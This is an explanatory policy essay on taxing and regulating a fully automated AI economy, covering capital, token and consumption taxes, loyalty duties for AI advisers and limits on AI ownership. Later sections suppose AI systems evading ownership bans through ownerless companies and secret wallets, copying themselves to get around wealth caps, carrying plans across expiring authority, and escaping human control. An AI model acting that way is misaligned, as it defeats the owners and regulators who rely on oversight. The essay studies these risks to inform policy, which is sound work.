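*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* compares these proposals in a model economy where computers and robots become the scarce input and eventually earn nearly all income. The table shows the long-run results under full automation, assuming that AI stays aligned with people and the state shares any revenue equally.

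| Policy | Changes who owns capital | Reduces income inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Yes | Yes |
| Tax on capital, including computers and robots | No | Yes |
| Permits to build computers and robots | No | Yes |
| Tax on land or energy | No | Somewhat |
| Tax on consumption | No | Somewhat |
| Tax on AI software or tokens | No | No |

The table has no row for basic income because its effect depends on who pays for it. A tax on AI software could reduce inequality more than a capital tax at first, since few people own the software, but it loses its effect as software becomes abundant and earns a smaller share of income. Permits work much like a capital tax, but they are harder to evade because a company must buy them before it builds anything.

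The economists mention wealth taxes but don't model them separately. They also don't account for people saving less or moving their money in response, so the table ranks the policies by what they could achieve and gives little information about their cost.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a wealth tax in which each percentage point eventually drives about 2% of household shares offshore, an estimate based on how rich people respond to such taxes today. With this effect included, the wealth tax cuts the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to 0.15, while an income tax that pays for a basic income barely changes it.

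### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel want a high tax on capital, with higher rates on larger fortunes. They accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, would distort the economy less. But it would let ownership of capital become increasingly concentrated, and they care about who holds power as well as what people can afford.

They also admit that a capital tax would do more damage after full automation than it does now. Today, lower saving makes a country poorer than it would have been but does not permanently slow its growth, which comes mainly from better technology. Once machines build machines, lower saving would slow growth permanently. If total capital would otherwise grow by 25% a year, and the state took 4% of that capital each year and gave it to people who spent it, growth would fall to 21%. After 20 years, the economy would be 45 times its original size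 instead of 87 times. Growth would fall less if the state handed out the money as investments that people had to keep, though the rich might still save less because of the tax.

Trammell and Patel expect taxes on large inheritances to reduce saving less than other capital taxes would, because people care less about their heirs' money than about their own. About half of what people leave is money they did not live long enough to spend. Mowshowitz replies that very rich people may stop dying, and that AIs owning capital need not die.

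A minimum spending rate would address the savings gap more directly, by stopping thrifty owners' wealth from outgrowing everyone else's. Trammell and Patel note that it amounts to a 100% tax on saving above some limit. Mowshowitz thinks owners would waste enormous amounts of resources just to meet the requirement, and doubts that anyone could define what counts as spending.

### Why capital would leave faster

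Owners rarely move a factory, but they can build the next one in another country. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. One raises its tax on capital, so she puts all her new investment in the other. If capital earns 5% a year and she reinvests everything, she will have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after around a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes less than a year.

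Full automation would also remove a main reason to stay, the need for skilled workers. Robot factories could operate in empty deserts, and perhaps in international waters or space, where no country collects tax. Equipment would become obsolete sooner, so owners would choose more often where to replace it. Wossnig's estimate that 2% of shares leave per point of tax could therefore be much too low for such an economy.

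Trammell and Patel conclude that countries would have to tax capital together. Albrecht objects that savers could avoid even a worldwide tax by spending their money instead of investing it. Suppose savers insist on earning 4% after tax, and a new tax takes half of all returns. Companies can then raise money only for machines that earn at least 8%. Machines that would have earned 6% never get built, and the workers who would have used them earn lower wages.

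Albrecht points out that taxing capital shrinks it more if machines can easily replace workers and factories can go anywhere, as Trammell and Patel assume. TaxProf Blog reports that he has since attacked taxes on computing power under the headline "A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea".

Albrecht's objection is strongest during the transition, while most people still live on wages. Once wages are a tiny part of income, lower wages do workers little harm, and the main drawback of a tax is slower growth. He also counts the wages lost to a tax but not the payments it could fund. In a very rich economy, even a small tax could support everyone if someone could collect it.

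AI owners might also respond to taxes differently from human savers. *Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) models an economy in which an AI system owns all the capital and people live on what the government takes from it. The system spends a fixed fraction on its own goals whatever the tax rate, so it never avoids the tax by spending more. The government's problem is like harvesting a forest, because the capital it doesn't take keeps growing.

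In the simplest version, the best yearly tax on the system's capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, estimated at about 4%. Suppose the system has $100 trillion, which grows to $120 trillion in a year after its own spending. A 4% tax raises $4.8 trillion, and revenue then grows by about 15% a year. A 50% tax raises $60 trillion at first, but it shrinks the capital so fast that by the fifth year it raises less than the 4% tax would. If people are less willing to wait for future gains, the best rate in this example rises to about 11%.

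Such a tax would give people an income without making them owners again, unless they invested some of it. The tax would also require a government strong enough to collect it from an AI system that owns the whole economy. Taxing AI systems while they still own little would be easier. If their wealth grew 3 percentage points a year faster than people's, a yearly tax of about 3% of that wealth would stop people's share of total wealth from falling.

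### Taxing consumption and tokens

Until AI systems absorb much of what the economy produces, Korinek and Lockwood prefer to tax consumption because this does not discourage investment. The economist Tyler Cowen makes similar suggestions in Marginal Revolution's *Taxation in a strong AI world* (2026). He would tax homes in good locations, luxuries such as yachts and paintings, and health care, on which he expects people to spend much more as they live longer. He doubts that capital will closely replace labour anytime soon. He also thinks that even an AI company without competitors would have to cut its prices and so pass on much of its gains, because it earns nothing from output it hoards.

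Mowshowitz warns that Cowen's taxes would speed up human disempowerment because they all fall on people and none fall on AI systems. Suppose people and AI systems each own $100 and earn 8%. People spend $4 and pay another $1 in consumption tax, while the AI systems reinvest everything and pay no tax. People's wealth then grows by 3% and the AI systems' by 8%. The warning holds if the government spends the $1 on courts, roads and other things that AI owners also use. If the government returns the $1 to people and they save it, the tax doesn't reduce people's total wealth, but the AI systems still contribute nothing.

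A token tax applies to AI itself by taxing tokens, the small pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads or writes. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a percentage charge on the price of tokens, which the government of the customer's country would collect. A country would therefore receive revenue even if it had no AI companies or data centres of its own.

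To enforce the tax, cloud companies would check how many tokens each AI company had sold. If the number could not be verified, the AI company would pay a standard amount based on average use. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's inner workings. Irwin and colleagues say that only these inspections work so far. Because a firm could avoid the tax by running a free model on its own computers, they also suggest an international register of advanced chips.

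Several Americans proposed charges on AI use in 2026, according to Wossnig. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, suggested a 10% surcharge on tokens to help displaced workers, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei mentioned a 3% levy on revenue from model use. The writer Dave Friedman objected that AI companies could shrink a per-token tax by changing how they divide text into tokens. He added that token prices have fallen about 200-fold a year. A fixed tax of $1 per million tokens would be 10% of a $10 price but 2,000% of a five-cent price. A percentage charge avoids both problems, though it raises less money as prices fall.

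Irwin and colleagues, like Korinek and Lockwood, would exempt business use, which is the bigger weakness for keeping people as owners. A person who asks a chatbot for holiday ideas would pay, but an AI-run company that used a billion tokens to choose its investments would not. Ending the exemption would make the company pay too, but it would also make production more expensive for everyone.

Countries that import AI can also struggle to tax the profits from it. In Wossnig's simulation, much of the profit leaves as licence fees to a foreign owner, and taxes on robots, computing or tokens largely miss it. A tax on AI companies' sales in the country, or on the fees as they cross the border, reaches it. The same taxes might work on AI owners based abroad, because a country could tax their sales within its borders without having to find their wealth.

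### Making AI advisers loyal

A duty of loyalty would require the firm behind an AI adviser to put the client's interests first and disclose any conflict. This could help protect clients from an adviser that costs them 1% a year without their noticing, a problem that taxes and grants don't address. US investment advisers already owe their clients this duty, even when a program gives the advice.

In 2022 the broker Charles Schwab paid $187 million to settle SEC charges over its automated adviser, without admitting or denying them. Schwab had advertised that it charged no advisory fee, but the program kept part of each client's money in cash, which Schwab's bank lent out at a profit. The SEC said Schwab's own analysis had shown the cash would lower clients' returns under most market conditions. A regulator with access to internal documents could find a loss few clients would have noticed, although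 it acted several years after the misleading statements began.

The law is less clear when a customer writes her own instructions for a general-purpose model, as Robinhood's customers can. The broker carries out the trades and another company supplies the model, so each could say it never gave advice. A new law could assign the duty to whichever company connects the agent to the customer's money. It could also ban payments from sellers to the agent's supplier and require the supplier to keep records that an auditor can check.

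Strict duties can price out small investors. Britain banned commissions on investment advice at the end of 2012, which removed one reason for bad recommendations. But clients then had to pay fees, and a government review in 2016 found that advice was too expensive for many people with modest savings. AI should make advice cheaper, but a firm that fears lawsuits may still refuse small accounts or offer them only the safest products.

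### Access to strong advisers

In Anthropic's Project Deal, people with the weaker model got worse prices and hardly noticed. If rich people had strong agents and everyone else had weak ones, many small losses like these would widen the wealth gap. Irwin and colleagues describe research on "agentic inequality", which covers whether people have agents, how good the agents are, and how many they can run.

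A government could run a public adviser, pay for people to use private ones, or require AI companies to sell everyone the same models at the same price. A subscription that costs $200 a year is 2% of a $10,000 account but only 0.002% of a $10 million one, so a subsidy would help small savers most. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested giving everyone a share of an advanced model's computing power, which they could use, sell or donate. People who most needed cash would probably sell their share and be left with weaker advice.

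Even if everyone had access to the same model, a large fund would have an advantage because it could run the model a thousand times longer on each decision. A simple public service that put most people's money in index funds and negotiated their large purchases would avoid much of this problem. If there were only one public adviser, it could lead millions of savers to sell the same shares at once. Giving people a choice of several different advisers would reduce that risk.

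### Laws that require human approval

The European Union's AI Act has the best-known rules on human oversight, which apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Companies must design these systems so that the people in charge can understand their limits, override their decisions and stop them. They must also make supervisors aware of automation bias. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

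Even then, they will cover little of AI investing. The high-risk list includes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, but not systems that trade or choose investments. For most systems on the list, the Act requires that a person be able to intervene, but it doesn't require a person to approve each decision.

A law requiring human approval makes more sense for rare decisions that are hard to reverse than for every trade. Approving every trade would be expensive and, since people tend to approve most requests with little scrutiny, probably not very effective. If an AI agent makes 10,000 trades a day and a person needs five minutes to check each one, the owner would need more than 100 full-time reviewers. The rarer decisions include selling a company, giving an AI system permanent control of assets and changing the goals it pursues. For these, the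 law could also require a waiting period and advice from an independent adviser who did not write the proposal.

### Limits on AI ownership and independence

The state laws that deny AI systems legal personhood stop them from owning property openly, but AI systems could still get around the ban through ownerless companies and secret wallets. A government could close the first gap by requiring every company to name the people who ultimately own it, and dissolving any company that cannot. In March 2025, however, the US Treasury exempted American companies from a rule that would have made them report their owners. Governments could also require exchanges and cloud companies to identify the person behind each account, which would make money in secret wallets harder to spend.

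A cap would let AI systems own a small amount of capital, perhaps enough to give them a stake in the property system, as Assadi wants. But a cap of $1 million per system would not limit their total wealth if one system could make a million copies of itself and hold $1 trillion across them. The cap would have to apply to the combined wealth of all AI systems, for example through a tax that rose as the total approached 1% of all capital.

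Beren Millidge would go further than a ban on ownership. He wants people to remain the only agents that coherently pursue their own goals over long periods. He would allow AI agents that automate a business process or organise an event, as long as they follow human instructions. He would outlaw AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs without human control. He thinks regulators could require a human in the loop, or at least systems that people can audit and control.

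Companies should lose little from a rule restricting AI agents on long tasks if Millidge is right that they have little reason to build independent agents when obedient ones are more useful. He also says regulation has held back nuclear power and genetic engineering, on what he considers much weaker grounds. But short and long tasks are hard to separate in investing. A pension fund has to plan for 40 years. If an AI agent's authority expired every three months unless a person renewed it, the agent could leave notes for its successor and carry on the same plan through 160 renewals, so the rule would protect the owner only if she sometimes refused to renew.

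Millidge expects some AI systems to escape human control eventually, through research, malice or a slow drift towards autonomy. He sees the monopoly as a temporary measure until people can merge with AI and compete on equal terms. People who reject that goal would have to maintain the monopoly forever.

### The cost of acting alone

Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One requires human approval for major decisions and grows by 20% a year, while the other has no such rule and grows by 30%. After ten years the country with the rule has 31% of their combined output, and after 20 years it has 17%. Trammell and Patel worry that whichever country attracted the most capital could soon outgrow the rest of the world combined, and then threaten countries that tried to punish it for undercutting their taxes. Today's tax havens cannot do this because their small populations limit their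 economies.

The cautious country's citizens don't have to become poorer than their neighbours. If they own shares in companies worldwide, they earn the higher returns too, and universal basic capital would keep paying them wherever the companies moved. But the other country's courts would decide whether to honour their shares, and its government would have the larger army.

Some policies do much less economic harm than others when a country adopts them alone. A duty of loyalty or a register of company owners hardly slows production, and may even attract savers who want protection. A high capital tax or a strict limit on AI autonomy gives companies a strong reason to leave. Governments of large markets have more freedom to adopt such policies because companies want to sell there. Irwin and colleagues note that the EU passed its privacy law and the AI Act despite American opposition. But the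 United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies.

The most advanced chips and models are still concentrated in a few countries, mainly the United States and China. An agreement between those two to tax AI-held capital or ban self-supporting AI systems would cover most of the world's capacity to build such systems. The agreement would become harder to reach and enforce once robot factories could operate anywhere.
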